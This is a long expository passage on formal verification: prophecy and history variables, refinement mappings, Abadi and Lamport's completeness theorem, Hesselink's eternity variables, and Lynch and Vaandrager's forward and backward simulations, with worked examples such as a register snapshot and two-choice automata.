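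But no refinement mapping exists. Suppose the implementation has just received 5. If the mapping takes this state to one where the specification has also received 5, the implementation may then cancel the input, but the specification has no step that removes an input without producing an average. If the mapping takes it to a state where the specification is still waiting for an input, the implementation may then process 5, but the specification can't produce a new average before receiving a number.

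The prophecy variable p is either "do" or "undo" and predicts whether the system will process or cancel the next input. The mapping hides the input if p is "undo" and shows it if p is "do". Suppose the system has processed 3 and will next receive 5, which it will cancel, and then 7, which it will process.

| Step of the implementation | p during the step | Input in the specification afterwards | Step of the specification |
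|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arrives | undo | none | stuttering step |
| the system cancels 5 | undo, then do | none | stuttering step |
| 7 arrives | do | 7 | input |
| the system displays (3 + 7)/2 = 5 | do | none | output |

If inputs wait in a queue, p can be a sequence with one prediction for each input. With the inputs 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and the predictions do, undo, undo, do, undo, the mapping sets the specification's queue to 3, 4. If the system may process the inputs in any order, p can attach a prediction to each member of a set. Lamport and Merz admit that their examples are unrealistically simple. Because the inputs are invisible, we could instead use a stuttering variable to add a step just before each output and map that step to the arrival of the input.

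#### Wrong predictions

A prediction may be impossible to fulfil. Lamport and Merz take a counter that can only go up and add a variable p that predicts either "go" or "stop", where "stop" is an action that can never happen. If p becomes "stop", the counter can only stutter forever. This adds no new behaviour, because a state machine without a liveness requirement may always halt. If a liveness requirement makes the counter keep going, it excludes every run in which p becomes "stop" and leaves the runs with correct guesses. This would be a strange way to specify a counter, but it is used only as a step in a proof.

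#### A snapshot of several registers

Their more realistic example is a simplified version of an algorithm by Yehuda Afek and colleagues. Several writers each have a register, and a reader must return the contents of all the registers as they were at a single moment. The reader goes through the registers repeatedly until two successive passes agree. Suppose one writer changes its register after the reader's second pass has read it. If no other register changes before the pass ends, the two passes agree and the reader returns the old values, so its read must take effect before the write. If another writer changes a register that the reader has yet to check, the passes differ, so the reader continues and may return the new values, in which case its read must take effect after the first write. The state at the time of the first write doesn't show which will happen.

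Lamport and Merz again use an intermediate specification, which keeps a list of every combination of register values that has existed since the read began and chooses one when the read ends. The prophecy variable predicts the list position of the combination that the reader will return, and a stuttering variable adds the step at which the read takes effect. The predicted position can be any positive integer, so P6 would have forbidden this variable.

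#### Prophecy constants

Some proofs need a guess about the entire run. Suppose a counter x starts at 0 and must eventually stop, while the specification counts down the remaining steps, y, from a number chosen at the start. That number has infinitely many possible values, so a 1988 prophecy variable can't supply the right one without violating P6. Lamport and Merz use a prophecy constant, a number n that stays the same throughout the run. They consider only the runs in which x never exceeds n, and map y to n − x. Every run has such an n because the counter eventually stops, so proving the claim for every n covers all runs. Wim Hesselink's "eternity variables" of 2005 are essentially a special case of prophecy constants.

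### Prophecy in proof tools

Much of the later work that Lamport and Merz survey builds prophecy into programs with two statements. A "havoc" statement gives a variable an arbitrary value from some set, and a later "assume" statement abandons the run if that value was wrong. A proof can then use the value before the program has determined it. This allows forward reasoning, as Lamport and Merz's own method does. Their method predicts actions rather than the value of a variable, which they say makes structured predictions such as sequences easier to handle.

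Other researchers have built prophecy into program logics, which are systems of rules for proving claims about code. In 2020, for example, Ralf Jung and colleagues published a version for separation logic, which people use to reason about programs that share memory. Prophecy also helps with model checking, in which software explores the states of a system. To prove that something eventually happens, one can add a variable that predicts how many steps it will take.

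Lamport and Merz argue that methods tied to a programming language are more limited than TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems as state machines, because their proofs have to follow the structure of the program and can't express the full range of liveness requirements. They checked their examples with the TLA+ tools. Surfing Complexity has published a TLA+ model of the Herlihy and Wing queue with a prophecy variable, based on the construction in Lamport's book.

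## The completeness theorem and its three conditions

For each missing refinement mapping so far, someone had to devise the auxiliary variables it needed. Abadi and Lamport proved that suitable variables always exist if the two descriptions meet three conditions. In his note on their paper, Lamport recalls having a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all one needed and suggesting that Abadi try to prove it. Abadi came back a few weeks later with the results, and the hunch was right, but only under conditions that Lamport hadn't suspected. Abadi, however, remembers Lamport having a clearer picture of the final theorem. When they rewrote the proofs in a more detailed format, they found several minor errors, but none in the results.

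Suppose that S1 implements S2. The theorem is that if

- S1 is machine closed,
- S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, and
- S2 is internally continuous,

then we can add a history variable to S1, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that a refinement mapping exists from the final system to S2. The prophecy variable is of the general kind, which can also add stuttering steps. Bengt Jonsson and Eugene Stark had already proved similar results for smaller classes of descriptions.

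### Machine closure

A description allows the behaviours in P = M ∩ L, where M is the set of behaviours its state machine allows and L is its supplementary property. The description is machine closed if every finite sequence of states that the machine can generate can be extended to a behaviour in P. In symbols, M = cl(P), where the closure cl(P) contains every behaviour whose finite prefixes are all prefixes of behaviours in P. The state machine alone then specifies safety, and L never rules out a step that the machine permits.

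*Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2005) gives an example of a specification that is not machine closed. A number k starts at 0. From 0 it jumps to any positive whole number, and from any other value it falls by 2. The supplementary property L requires k to equal 0 infinitely often. If k jumps from 0 to 5, it then passes through 3, 1, −1 and −3 and never returns to 0. L therefore rules out odd numbers, even though the state machine allows them.

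The theorem needs machine closure because otherwise L could contain the entire specification. Let S2 be a clock that starts at 12 and advances by one hour at a time. Let S1 also start at 12 and show the same hours, but with a state machine that can jump from any hour to any other, and let L1 contain exactly the behaviours that S2 allows. S1 implements S2 because both have the same behaviours. But S1's state machine can step from 12 to 5. By R3, a refinement mapping must turn this into a step of S2, and by R1 it can't change the hour, so S2 would also have to step from 12 to 5. S2 can't do this, so no refinement mapping from S1 to S2 exists.

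Auxiliary variables don't help here. A history variable never blocks an original step, and a prophecy variable leaves each original step possible from at least one copy of its starting state. The step from 12 to 5 therefore remains possible in every augmented version of S1.

Lamport and Merz recommend machine closure for all system descriptions, except in rare cases. Hesselink encourages doing without it whenever this makes a description clearer. All three accept augmented systems that lack it. For example, a counter that must keep going but has a wrong prediction of "stop" is stuck, so no allowed behaviour begins with its run so far. The lack of machine closure is harmless here because the theorem requires it only of the original S1.

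### Finite invisible nondeterminism

If we watch S2 for a while without seeing its internal state, we can ask how many different runs of S2 would have looked the same. S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism if the answer is always finite. More exactly, for every visible behaviour η of S2 and every n, the set

{ ♮(σ|m) : m > 0, σ ∈ P2, Π(σ|m) ≃ η|n }

must be finite. Here σ|m is the first m states of σ, Π keeps only the visible part, ≃ means "equal up to stuttering", and ♮ removes the stuttering steps, so that runs which differ only in stuttering count once.

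S2 may still choose among infinitely many possibilities if the choice is immediately visible. For instance, a queue can accept any whole number because the observer sees which number goes in. The condition excludes systems that choose any whole number internally and reveal it later.

A state machine specified without a liveness requirement can still impose one if it makes a hidden choice among infinitely many values. Abadi and Lamport describe a machine that shows 0, then shows 1 and invisibly picks a natural number n. It can count n more steps and then must stop, so an observer sees a counter that always stops eventually. No finite observation could rule out endless counting, so the visible behaviours don't form a safety property. Abadi and Lamport prove that this can't happen if the machine has finite invisible nondeterminism. Conversely, they show that for any visible safety property,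 some machine of this kind generates it, with an internal state that records everything visible so far.

The counter used to introduce prophecy constants shows why the theorem needs the condition. S2 starts with a hidden limit j on the number of steps it can still take, and j can be any natural number. S1 has no j, but must eventually stop. Both have the same visible behaviours. S1 is machine closed, because it can still stop after any finite number of steps, and S2 is internally continuous, because it has no supplementary requirement.

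Suppose that we could add auxiliary variables to S1 and find a refinement mapping. For any one initial record of the history variable, P6 allows only finitely many initial guesses. The mapping turns each guess into a value of j, so there is a largest such value, say 1,000. But S1 can count to 1,001 from this record, and some initial guess must fit that run. The mapping would then produce a run of S2 that takes 1,001 counting steps from a j of at most 1,000, which is impossible.

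Limiting the guesses doesn't solve the problem. If we admit only guesses below 1,000, each state has finitely many guesses, as P6 requires. But a state with the guess 999 needs a predecessor with the guess 1,000, which we have excluded, so the prophecy variable violates P4 instead. Hesselink discusses a similar prophecy variable, which he calls a "doomsday prophet" because it predicts when all activity must end.

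### Internal continuity

Let O2 be the set of visible behaviours of S2. S2 is internally continuous if every complete behaviour σ with Π(σ) ∈ O2 and σ ∈ cl(P2) also belongs to P2. So if S2 forbids a complete behaviour, we can tell either from its visible part, which may be infinite, or from some finite prefix of the complete behaviour. A description that specifies only a safety property always meets this condition.

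The counterexample again uses a counter. S2 has a hidden bit b, which it chooses at the start and never changes. Its supplementary property requires the counter to stop eventually if b is true and to count forever if b is false. S1 is the same counter without the bit, and may stop at any point or count forever. Each implements the other. S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism because b has only two possible values. Both descriptions are machine closed.

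S2 is not internally continuous because it forbids endless counting with b true, and this violation can't be detected from the visible part of the behavior or from any finite piece of it. The visible part is allowed because S2 permits endless counting when b is false. Every finite piece is allowed because a counter with b true may count for any finite number of steps before stopping.

A refinement mapping would have to set b at the start according to whether S1 will ever stop. Suppose that some prophecy variable made this possible, and consider the runs that stop at 1, at 2, at 3 and so on. The mapping must set b to true throughout each of them. The prophecy variable allows only finitely many guesses in each state, so an argument like König's lemma gives an endless run in which every finite beginning is shared by infinitely many of the stopping runs. The mapping depends only on the current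 state, so it sets b to true throughout the endless run as well. But S2 requires b to be false there, so R4 fails. Abadi and Lamport show that adding a history variable first makes no difference.

One can always remove this obstacle by adding to L2 every behaviour that the state machine generates and whose visible part S2 already allows. In the example, b would then no longer have to match what the counter does. The change leaves the visible behaviours of S2 the same, and S2 keeps its finite invisible nondeterminism if its state machine had it.

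### The construction

To prove the theorem, Abadi and Lamport use the largest possible records. The history variable h is the entire run of S1 so far, including internal states. The prophecy variable p is a finite run of S2, without stuttering, that looks the same as h to an observer and is the beginning of some behaviour in P2. The refinement mapping returns the last state of p:

f(s, h, p) = last(p)

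At the start, h and p each contain one state. The augmented system can then do any of the following, as long as h and p still look the same afterwards:

- take a step of S1, which adds a state to h, and leave p unchanged,
- take a step of S1 and also add one state to p, or
- leave s and h unchanged and add one state to p.

The last option provides the extra steps needed when S2 takes more steps than S1. The proof uses each of the theorem's assumptions at a specific point.

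| What the proof needs | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| The history variable never blocks a step (H4) | S1 is machine closed, so the run so far and the next step always form the beginning of an allowed run |
| Every state has at least one guess (P6) | S1 implements S2, so some run of S2 matches h |
| Every state has only finitely many guesses (P6) | S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism |
| Every guess has an earlier guess that leads to it (P4) | We can remove states from the end of p |
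| f preserves the visible part (R1) | h and p end in states that look the same |
| f preserves initial states (R2) | p starts as a single initial state of S2 |
| f preserves steps (R3) | p grows by at most one step of S2 at a time |
| f preserves the supplementary property (R4) | S2 is internally continuous |

The last row needs a longer argument. Applying f to each state of an infinite run of the augmented system gives a sequence of states. Every finite beginning of this sequence is the beginning of some behaviour in P2, because p always is. The visible part of the whole sequence is a visible behaviour of S1, so S2 allows it. The whole sequence therefore belongs to P2 by internal continuity.

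Although p contains only states that S2 would already have passed through, it is a prophecy variable because choosing a past for S2 amounts to guessing the future of S1. Several runs of S2 may match the same h with different internal states, and what S1 does next determines which of them can continue. The system can add to p but never revise it, so if p contains the wrong internal states, the next step of S1 may be blocked, which H4 forbids for a history variable. Going backwards is always possible, because cutting off the end of a longer p gives a shorter one.

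Beutner and Finkbeiner, in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, discuss the related problem of showing that every run has a matching run. One method treats this as a game in which one player builds a run step by step while the other must build a matching run. The method takes little computation but is incomplete, because the second player may have to choose a step without knowing how the first will continue.

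### Two binary values

A two-value version of the system that displays ten values illustrates the construction. Each value is 0 or 1. The screen is blank at first, and then shows only the latest value and whether it is the first or the second. S1 chooses each value as it displays it and has no internal state. S2 chooses both values at the start and keeps them in a list. Neither has a liveness requirement, so all three conditions hold.

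S1 has five states, namely the blank screen and two possible values in each of two positions. If h leaves out stuttering steps, adding it gives seven states, because h still contains the first value after the second appears. We then pair each state with every run of S2 that matches its h. The blank screen matches four runs, one for each of the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11. The two states after the first value match two runs each, 00 and 01 if the value is 0, and 10 and 11 if it is 1. The four states after the second value match one run each. The final system has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 states.

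If the initial guess is the list 01, the run continues like this:

| Screen of S1 | h | p | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | (blank, 01) | (blank, 01) |
| first: 0 | blank; first: 0 | (blank, 01); (first: 0, 01) | (first: 0, 01) |
| second: 1 | blank; first: 0; second: 1 | (blank, 01); (first: 0, 01); (second: 1, 01) | (second: 1, 01) |

S2 also has twelve states, and f maps each state of the augmented system to a different one of them. The steps correspond too, so adding h and p has turned S1 into a copy of S2. In the general construction, f also depends only on p, not on s or h. The condition on p depends only on S1's visible behaviours, so the same f would work for any other implementation with the same visible behaviours, whatever its internal states.

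### What the theorem does not provide

The three conditions are not necessary for a refinement mapping to exist. For example, any description implements itself, and the identity function is a refinement mapping that proves it, even if the description breaks all three conditions.

The three conditions are also slightly stronger than necessary. Abadi and Lamport point out that P2 need not satisfy the two conditions on S2, as long as some subset of P2's behaviours satisfies them and has the same visible behaviours as P2.

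The theorem is about sets and functions, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can write the auxiliary variables or the mapping in a particular language. Abadi and Lamport leave open which languages are expressive enough to do so. They also ask which properties have descriptions that meet the conditions on S2. Every property does in a very expressive language, because a description without internal state meets both conditions trivially, while possibly none does in a very limited one. The question is interesting for languages in between, such as various temporal logics, which describe what happens over time.

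The construction also does not help anyone find out whether S1 implements S2, because we know that every h has a matching p only by assuming that it does. A proof still requires finding a variable for which the conditions can be checked without that assumption. In practice, such a variable usually records or predicts much less than h and p do. One example is the four-valued counter for the three-bit clock.

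Lamport and Merz raise a similar objection to their own version of the theorem, in which a constant predicts the entire run. They write that such a proof "just places a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". If a state contains a whole run, reasoning about single states is no simpler than reasoning about runs, and the states would be too complex for a model checker to handle.

### A separate result for safety

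Without internal continuity, refinement mappings may fail to prove that S1 satisfies the liveness requirement of S2, but they can still prove that the state machine of S1 implements the state machine of S2, with both supplementary properties left out. Abadi and Lamport show that the first state machine implements the second if S1 is machine closed, the state machine of S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, and S1 implements S2.

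To see why, consider the first n steps of any run of S1's state machine. Because S1 is machine closed, these steps can continue as a run that satisfies L1. S2 allows the visible part of that run, so S2's state machine can produce everything visible in the first n steps. This holds for every n, so finite invisible nondeterminism lets us combine the matching runs of S2 into a single infinite one, as in the earlier arguments with König's lemma.

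Once we leave out the supplementary properties, all three conditions of the completeness theorem hold, so suitable auxiliary variables and a refinement mapping exist for the two state machines. In the example with the hidden bit, we don't need auxiliary variables. The mapping can set b to true in every state, which proves that S1 starts at 0 and always counts up by one, but not that b correctly indicates whether S1 will stop.

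One can therefore always use refinement mappings to prove safety by choosing suitable descriptions. Abadi and Lamport write that they don't know whether anything similar holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

### Why we can't simply drop the finiteness condition

We could drop both conditions on S2 if we replaced P6 with only the requirement that adding the prophecy variable must not change the visible behaviours. The prophecy variable could then contain a complete, infinite behaviour τ of S2 and a position n in it. At each step, n increases by one, and the refinement mapping returns the nth state of τ.

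But before we can use this variable in a proof, we have to show that adding it to S1 removes no visible behaviour. A behaviour of S1 remains possible only if some behaviour τ of S2 matches its visible part. We would therefore first have to prove that S1 implements S2, which is what the proof is meant to establish.

P1 to P6 avoid this circularity because we can check them on states and steps without knowing whether S1 implements S2. Abadi and Lamport therefore consider the more general theorem of little practical value and don't state it formally.

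### Eternity variables

Hesselink wanted predictions without a finiteness condition because one might need to guess the sequence number of a future database transaction. A specification should allow the database to run indefinitely, so it can't limit that number.

His solution is an eternity variable m, which gets an arbitrary value at the start and never changes. A relation R lists the values of m that each state permits. We discard any run that reaches a state that doesn't permit its value of m. The only requirement is that every behaviour x0, x1, x2, … of S1 has at least one value m with (xi, m) ∈ R for all i.

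S1 therefore loses no behaviour. Given any behaviour, we choose a value that all its states permit and attach it to each of them. Because we don't build a sequence of guesses backwards, we don't need König's lemma, and m can have infinitely many values.

In one of Hesselink's examples, S1 counts up in a visible variable j and eventually sets a marker b and stops. S2 chooses the final number in its first step. R requires j ≤ m while S1 is counting and j = m once b is true. A run that ends at 3 therefore satisfies R only if m = 3. With m = 5, it violates R when S1 sets b, and with m = 2, it violates R when j reaches 3. The refinement mapping uses m as the number S2 chose.

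Hesselink proves a completeness theorem for history variables followed by an eternity variable and a refinement mapping. As in the circular method above, m is an entire behaviour of S2, and the history variable determines the position in it. The theorem doesn't require finite invisible nondeterminism or machine closure. Machine closure is unnecessary because R can leave a state without any permitted value of m. This removes the clock's jump from 12 to 5, which never occurs in an allowed run.

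He also replaces internal continuity with a weaker condition called preservation of quiescence. Whenever S1 may stop forever in its current state, S2 must be allowed to stop in the corresponding state. Otherwise, S1 could stop in a state that maps to one where S2 must continue. The hidden-bit example violates even this condition. S1 could stop at any moment, but b must be false while S1 counts forever, and S2 may not stop while b is false.

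Lamport and Merz also avoid this condition in their version of the theorem. They add a stuttering variable that changes forever, so the augmented system never halts, even if everything an observer can see has stopped. For the example with the hidden bit, they use a prophecy constant that predicts whether the run will stop, and the mapping sets b based on that prediction.

Hesselink's requirement on R is about complete behaviours, which refinement mappings were supposed to avoid, and satisfying it in the completeness proof requires knowing that S1 implements S2. Hesselink says that in practice one can choose R so that the requirement is trivial. For example, suppose a counter rises and falls back to 0 infinitely often, and S2 must announce each peak in advance. Let q be a history variable that lists the peaks so far, and let m be an infinite list. R requires m to agree with q on every peak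 that q already contains.

| Peaks so far, q | Lists m that R permits |
|---|---|
| none | all |
| 3 | those that start with 3 |
| 3, 1 | those that start with 3, 1 |
| 3, 1, 4 | those that start with 3, 1, 4 |

Entries in q never change, so for any run we can take m to be the complete list of its peaks. We can then check everything else on states and steps. Hesselink used this approach for a database problem and verified the proof with the theorem prover NQTHM. But his completeness proof uses a different relation, so it doesn't guarantee that an R this simple always exists.

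Lamport and Merz still prefer variables that make new predictions during the run. Most practical problems require many predictions, and a constant has to encode all of them in a single value from the start.

### Finding auxiliary variables automatically

None of these theorems gives a practical procedure for finding auxiliary variables, and researchers have tried to build one into their tools. Much of this work concerns programs that use arrays. Proving that no element of an array is ever negative normally requires a claim about every position at once, which is difficult for automatic provers. A prophecy variable can instead hold a guess of a single position where the claim will fail. The proof then only has to consider that position, and it covers the whole array because the guess is arbitrary.

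*Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (2021) presents a technique that adds prophecy variables automatically. It starts with a simplified model of the arrays, so the model checker may report a violation that can't occur in the real system. The tool uses this false alarm to refine the model and add prophecy variables, then tries again. The remaining proof doesn't involve arrays or claims about all their positions. The implementation outperformed the best existing tools on most of the four sets of test problems.

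Despite that success, Vick and McMillan's *Synthesizing History and Prophecy Variables for Symbolic Model Checking* (2023) still describes automatic synthesis as an open problem. Vick and McMillan also learn from false alarms, but look for history variables as well as prophecy variables. Their methods, which they tested on array programs with several loops, are heuristics and may fail even if suitable variables exist.

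Liveness proofs have so far needed more human input. In *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021), the prophecy variables predict whether certain statements about the future will hold. The tool extracts these statements from invariants (claims that hold in every reachable state) that the user has to supply. The method can't be complete, and although it worked on difficult examples and simplified some proofs, the user still needed ingenuity and a deep understanding of the protocol.

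Two works from 2026 automate other parts of the task. In *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026) show how to check whether a proposed prophecy variable is legitimate. They construct a second system that can reach a bad state if and only if the variable is not legitimate, so ordinary methods for proving safety can do the check. They tried their approach on Raft and several versions of Paxos, protocols that let a group of computers agree even if some fail. In some cases it greatly simplified the claims that the proof needed. They also reason backwards from a hypothetical violation, which in their case study helped to find useful prophecy variables that would have been hard to find by forward reasoning alone. They suggest that simpler claims may make such proofs easier to automate.

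*Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) explains that a person must decide what each variable should record or predict and specify it in a special language. A prophecy variable might stand for a set of expressions in the program under analysis. The specification constrains these sets, and the values of the variables are the smallest or largest sets that satisfy the constraints.

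## Forward and backward simulations

We add history and prophecy variables to S1 so that a function can map its states to those of S2. We can also leave S1 unchanged and use a relation, which may link one state of S1 to several states of S2. For example, no function can recover the set in MinMax1 from the two numbers in MinMax2, but we can relate the state with min = 3 and max = 8 to {3, 8}, {3, 5, 8} and every other set with that minimum and maximum. If 10 arrives, adding it to any of these sets gives a set with minimum 3 and maximum 10, so the relation still holds.

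Lynch and Vaandrager call this kind of relation a forward simulation. They also define backward simulations, which serve the same purpose as prophecy variables, and they use both kinds of simulation to give a short proof of a version of Abadi and Lamport's theorem.

### Automata and traces

Lynch and Vaandrager describe a system by the actions it performs instead of by the visible part of its states. An automaton has states, one or more of which are start states, a set of actions, and steps that each lead from one state to another and are labeled with an action. The action τ is internal, and all others are external, meaning that an observer can see them.

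An execution begins in a start state and follows a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Its trace is the sequence of its external actions. S1 implements S2 if every trace of S1 is also a trace of S2. These automata have no supplementary property, so they may stop at any time, and the theory covers safety but not liveness.

Two automata can have the same finite traces but different infinite ones. Suppose one automaton counts up from 0 and performs the action *a* at each step. Another starts at any natural number and counts down by 1 until it reaches 0, performing *a* at each step. Both can perform *a* any finite number of times, but only the one that counts up can perform it forever.

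### Three definitions

We say that S2 matches a step of S1 if it gets from one state to another in finitely many steps whose only external action is that of the S1 step. If the S1 step is internal, S2 must take only internal steps or none.

A refinement is a function r from the states of S1 to those of S2.

- r takes each start state of S1 to a start state of S2.
- If S1 has a step from s to t, S2 can match it by going from r(s) to r(t).

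Unlike Abadi and Lamport's refinement mapping, this allows S2 to take several steps for one step of S1. If the external actions are the changes of the minute, the one-second clock can match each tick of the ten-second clock with ten of its own, so the ten-second clock no longer needs a stuttering variable to implement the one-second clock.

A forward simulation is a relation f between the states of S1 and those of S2.

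- f relates each start state of S1 to at least one start state of S2.
- If S1 has a step from s to t, and f relates s to u, then S2 can match the step by going from u to some v that f relates to t.

A backward simulation is a relation b with the following properties.

- b is total, which means that it relates each state of S1 to at least one state of S2.
- b relates start states of S1 only to start states of S2.
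- If S1 has a step from s to t, and b relates t to v, then S2 can match the step by going to v from some u that b relates to s.

With a forward simulation, we follow an execution of S1 from the start and extend a matching execution of S2 step by step. With a backward simulation, we choose a state of S2 for the last state of a finite execution of S1 and work back to the beginning.

Without totality, the empty relation would be a backward simulation between any two automata, because it contains no pair to violate the other conditions. A forward simulation doesn't need totality, because the start states provide a first related pair and every step leads to another.

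Totality is not enough for infinite traces, because an infinite execution has no last state to work back from. If S1 is the automaton that counts up and S2 is the one that counts down, relating every state of S1 to every state of S2 gives a backward simulation, because every state of S2 is a start state and S2 can reach any n by doing a from state n + 1. But S1 can do a forever and S2 can't. For infinite traces, Lynch and Vaandrager therefore require b to be image-finite, meaning that it relates each state of S1 to only finitely many states of S2. König's lemma then gives an infinite execution of S2, as it did for prophecy variables.

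Jonsson found a weaker condition, which Hesselink also uses. It requires each infinite run to pass infinitely often through states that have finitely many related states. Lynch and Vaandrager decided against it because checking it means reasoning about whole executions again.

### A late choice and an early choice

Machine L does a and then either b or c. Machine E does the same, but chooses between b and c at the a step.

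| Machine | Step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| L | l0 → l1 | a |
| L | l1 → l2 | b or c |
| E | e0 → eb | a |
| E | e0 → ec | a |
| E | eb → e2 | b |
| E | ec → e2 | c |

The start states are l0 and e0. Both machines have the traces a, ab, ac and the empty trace, so each implements the other.

There is a refinement from E to L that maps e0 to l0, eb and ec to l1, and e2 to l2. The step from eb to e2 becomes the b step from l1 to l2, and the step from ec to e2 becomes the c step.

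There is no forward simulation from L to E. It would have to relate l0 to e0, the only start state of E. When L does a, E can match that step only by going to eb or ec, so the relation must link l1 to at least one of them. But L can do either b or c from l1, while E can't do c from eb or b from ec. Linking l1 to both doesn't help, because E must be able to match L's next step from every related state.

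But there is a backward simulation from L to E, which relates l0 to e0, l1 to both eb and ec, and l2 to e2. For the a step, E must be able to reach both eb and ec from e0, which it can. For the b step, we need a state related to l1 from which b leads to e2, and eb is such a state. For the c step, we use ec. The relation is total and image-finite, so it proves that L implements E.

This proof depends on E having only one final state. Let E′ be the same machine, except that b leads from eb to fb and c leads from ec to fc. E′ has the same traces as E, but there is no backward simulation from L to E′. L can reach l2 by b or by c, so any state related to l2 would have to be reachable by b and also reachable by c, and E′ has no such state. There is still no forward simulation, for the same reason as before, so getting from L to E′ requires combining the two kinds.

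### What the simulations can prove

Lynch and Vaandrager's results use two special kinds of automata. An automaton is deterministic, as before, if its trace so far determines its current state, so internal steps can't change the state. L is deterministic, but E is not, because the action a leads to two states. A forest is an automaton in which exactly one execution leads to each state. L is not a forest, because two executions lead to l2.

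| What we know | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| There is a refinement or a forward simulation from S1 to S2 | none | Every trace of S1 is a trace of S2 |
| There is a backward simulation from S1 to S2 | none | Every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2 |
| There is a backward simulation from S1 to S2 | it is image-finite | Every trace of S1 is a trace of S2 |
| Every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2 | S1 is a forest and S2 is deterministic | There is a refinement from S1 to S2 |
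| Every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2 | S2 is deterministic | There is a forward simulation from S1 to S2 |
| Every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2 | S1 is a forest | There is a backward simulation from S1 to S2 |
| Every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2 | none | There is a forward simulation from S1 to some automaton C, and a backward simulation from C to S2 |

If S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, the backward simulations in the last two rows are image-finite. An automaton has finite invisible nondeterminism if it has finitely many start states and each finite sequence of external actions leads from any state to only finitely many states.

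When S1 is a forest, one trace leads to each state s. The backward simulation relates s to the states that S2 can reach by executions that have the same trace and stop as soon as it is complete. If we let S2 take further internal steps, a start state of S1 could be related to a state that is not a start state of S2.

To combine the two kinds, let the states of C be the finite traces of S1. C starts with the empty trace, and each external action adds itself to the end. C is both deterministic and a forest, so the table gives a forward simulation from S1 to C and a backward simulation from C to S2. For L and E′, they look like this:

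| State of L | State of C | Related states of E′ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | empty trace | e0 |
| l1 | a | eb, ec |
| l2 | ab | fb |
| l2 | ac | fc |

C records whether b or c happened, so it has two copies of l2, and the backward simulation can relate each copy to a different state.

C and the backward simulation would be the same for any other implementation with the same traces, as Abadi and Lamport's mapping was. Hesselink makes a similar point about his own, broader notion of simulation, which requires only that each behaviour of S1 is related state by state to some behaviour of S2. If S1 implements S2 without extra stuttering, relating every state of S1 to every state of S2 that looks the same always gives a simulation. He concludes that the mere existence of a simulation implies little, and that a smaller relation carries more information.

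The theory also extends to probabilistic systems. In *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations*, Hasuo replaces the relation with a function that gives each state of one system weights, totaling at most 1, on the states of the other. He proves that these forward and backward simulations are sound for finite trace inclusion, and that whenever the inclusion holds, a backward simulation followed by a forward one can prove it. His framework doesn't cover systems that have both probabilities and nondeterministic choices.

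### Simulations as auxiliary variables

Lynch and Vaandrager define a history relation from S1 to an automaton T as a forward simulation from S1 to T whose inverse is a refinement from T to S1. Because the inverse is a function, each state of T corresponds to exactly one state of S1, just as (s, h) corresponds to s. The refinement ensures that T does nothing that S1 can't do, and the forward simulation ensures that T can always follow S1, as H4 requires. Apart from the names of its states, T is then S1 with a history variable.

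A prophecy relation is a backward simulation whose inverse is a refinement. If it is image-finite, each state of S1 has finitely many guesses, as in P6. These definitions don't correspond exactly to the 1988 variables, because Abadi and Lamport treat stuttering slightly differently from how Lynch and Vaandrager treat internal actions.

The unfolding of S1, whose states are the finite executions of S1, is the largest example of a history relation. The function that maps each execution to its last state is a refinement from the unfolding to S1. The unfolding is always a forest, even if S1 isn't. The unfolding of L has four states, because l2 occurs once after b and once after c.

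The corresponding prophecy construction is called the guess of S1. Each of its states is a finite piece of an execution still to come, and each step removes the first action from that piece. Since every piece is finite, the construction seems to be useful only for finite traces.

#### Forward simulations and history

There is a forward simulation from S1 to S2 if and only if we can add history to S1 and then find a refinement to S2. To prove this, let f be a forward simulation, and let the states of T be the pairs (s, u) that f relates. T starts in pairs of start states and can take a step when both automata can make a move with the same action. Dropping u gives back S1, and dropping s gives a refinement from T to S2.

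The history variable is therefore u, a state that S2 could be in at this point. The condition on steps guarantees that we can update u whatever S1 does. For MinMax2, u is one of the sets with the right extremes. The earlier variable h, which collects the numbers received, is always one of these sets.

The converse holds because history relations and refinements are both forward simulations, and composing two forward simulations gives another.

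#### Backward simulations and prophecy

The same construction turns a backward simulation into a prophecy relation followed by a refinement. For L and E, it gives the pairs (l0, e0), (l1, eb), (l1, ec) and (l2, e2). From (l1, eb), the new machine can do b but not c, because E can't do c in eb. The second component is a prophecy variable that predicts b or c. The new machine has the same structure as E, so adding the prophecy variable has moved L's choice earlier, to the a step.

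#### Abadi and Lamport's result

Suppose that every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2. We can now construct the auxiliary variables in three steps.

1. Unfold S1. This adds a history variable and gives a forest T with the same traces.
2. Because T is a forest, there is a backward simulation from T to S2.
3. Replace this backward simulation with a prophecy relation from T to a new automaton U and a refinement from U to S2.

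So a history variable, a prophecy variable and a refinement are enough. If S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism, the prophecy relation is image-finite and the result also covers infinite traces. The other two conditions of the 1988 theorem don't appear because they concern the supplementary property, which these automata lack.

For finite traces, we can also add the prophecy variable first and the history variable afterwards. But Lynch and Vaandrager give a counterexample showing that an image-finite backward simulation followed by a forward one may not exist, even when S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism.

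### Deterministic specifications need no prophecy

If S2 is deterministic and every finite trace of S1 is a trace of S2, there is a forward simulation from S1 to S2. A history variable and a refinement are then enough to prove the inclusion, however late S1 makes its choices.

The forward simulation f relates s to u if some finite trace can lead S1 to s and S2 to u. The empty trace leads both automata to their start states, so f meets the condition on start states.

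Suppose that f relates s to u because both can follow the trace β, and that S1 takes a step from s to t.

- If the step is internal, β also leads S1 to t. So f relates t to u, and S2 can match the step by doing nothing.
- If the step has an external action a, then βa is a trace of S1 and therefore of S2. Some execution of S2 with this trace must exist, and after β it must be in u, because S2 has no other state it could be in. From u, it goes on to do a and reaches some state v. So S2 can match the step, and f relates t to v because both can follow βa.

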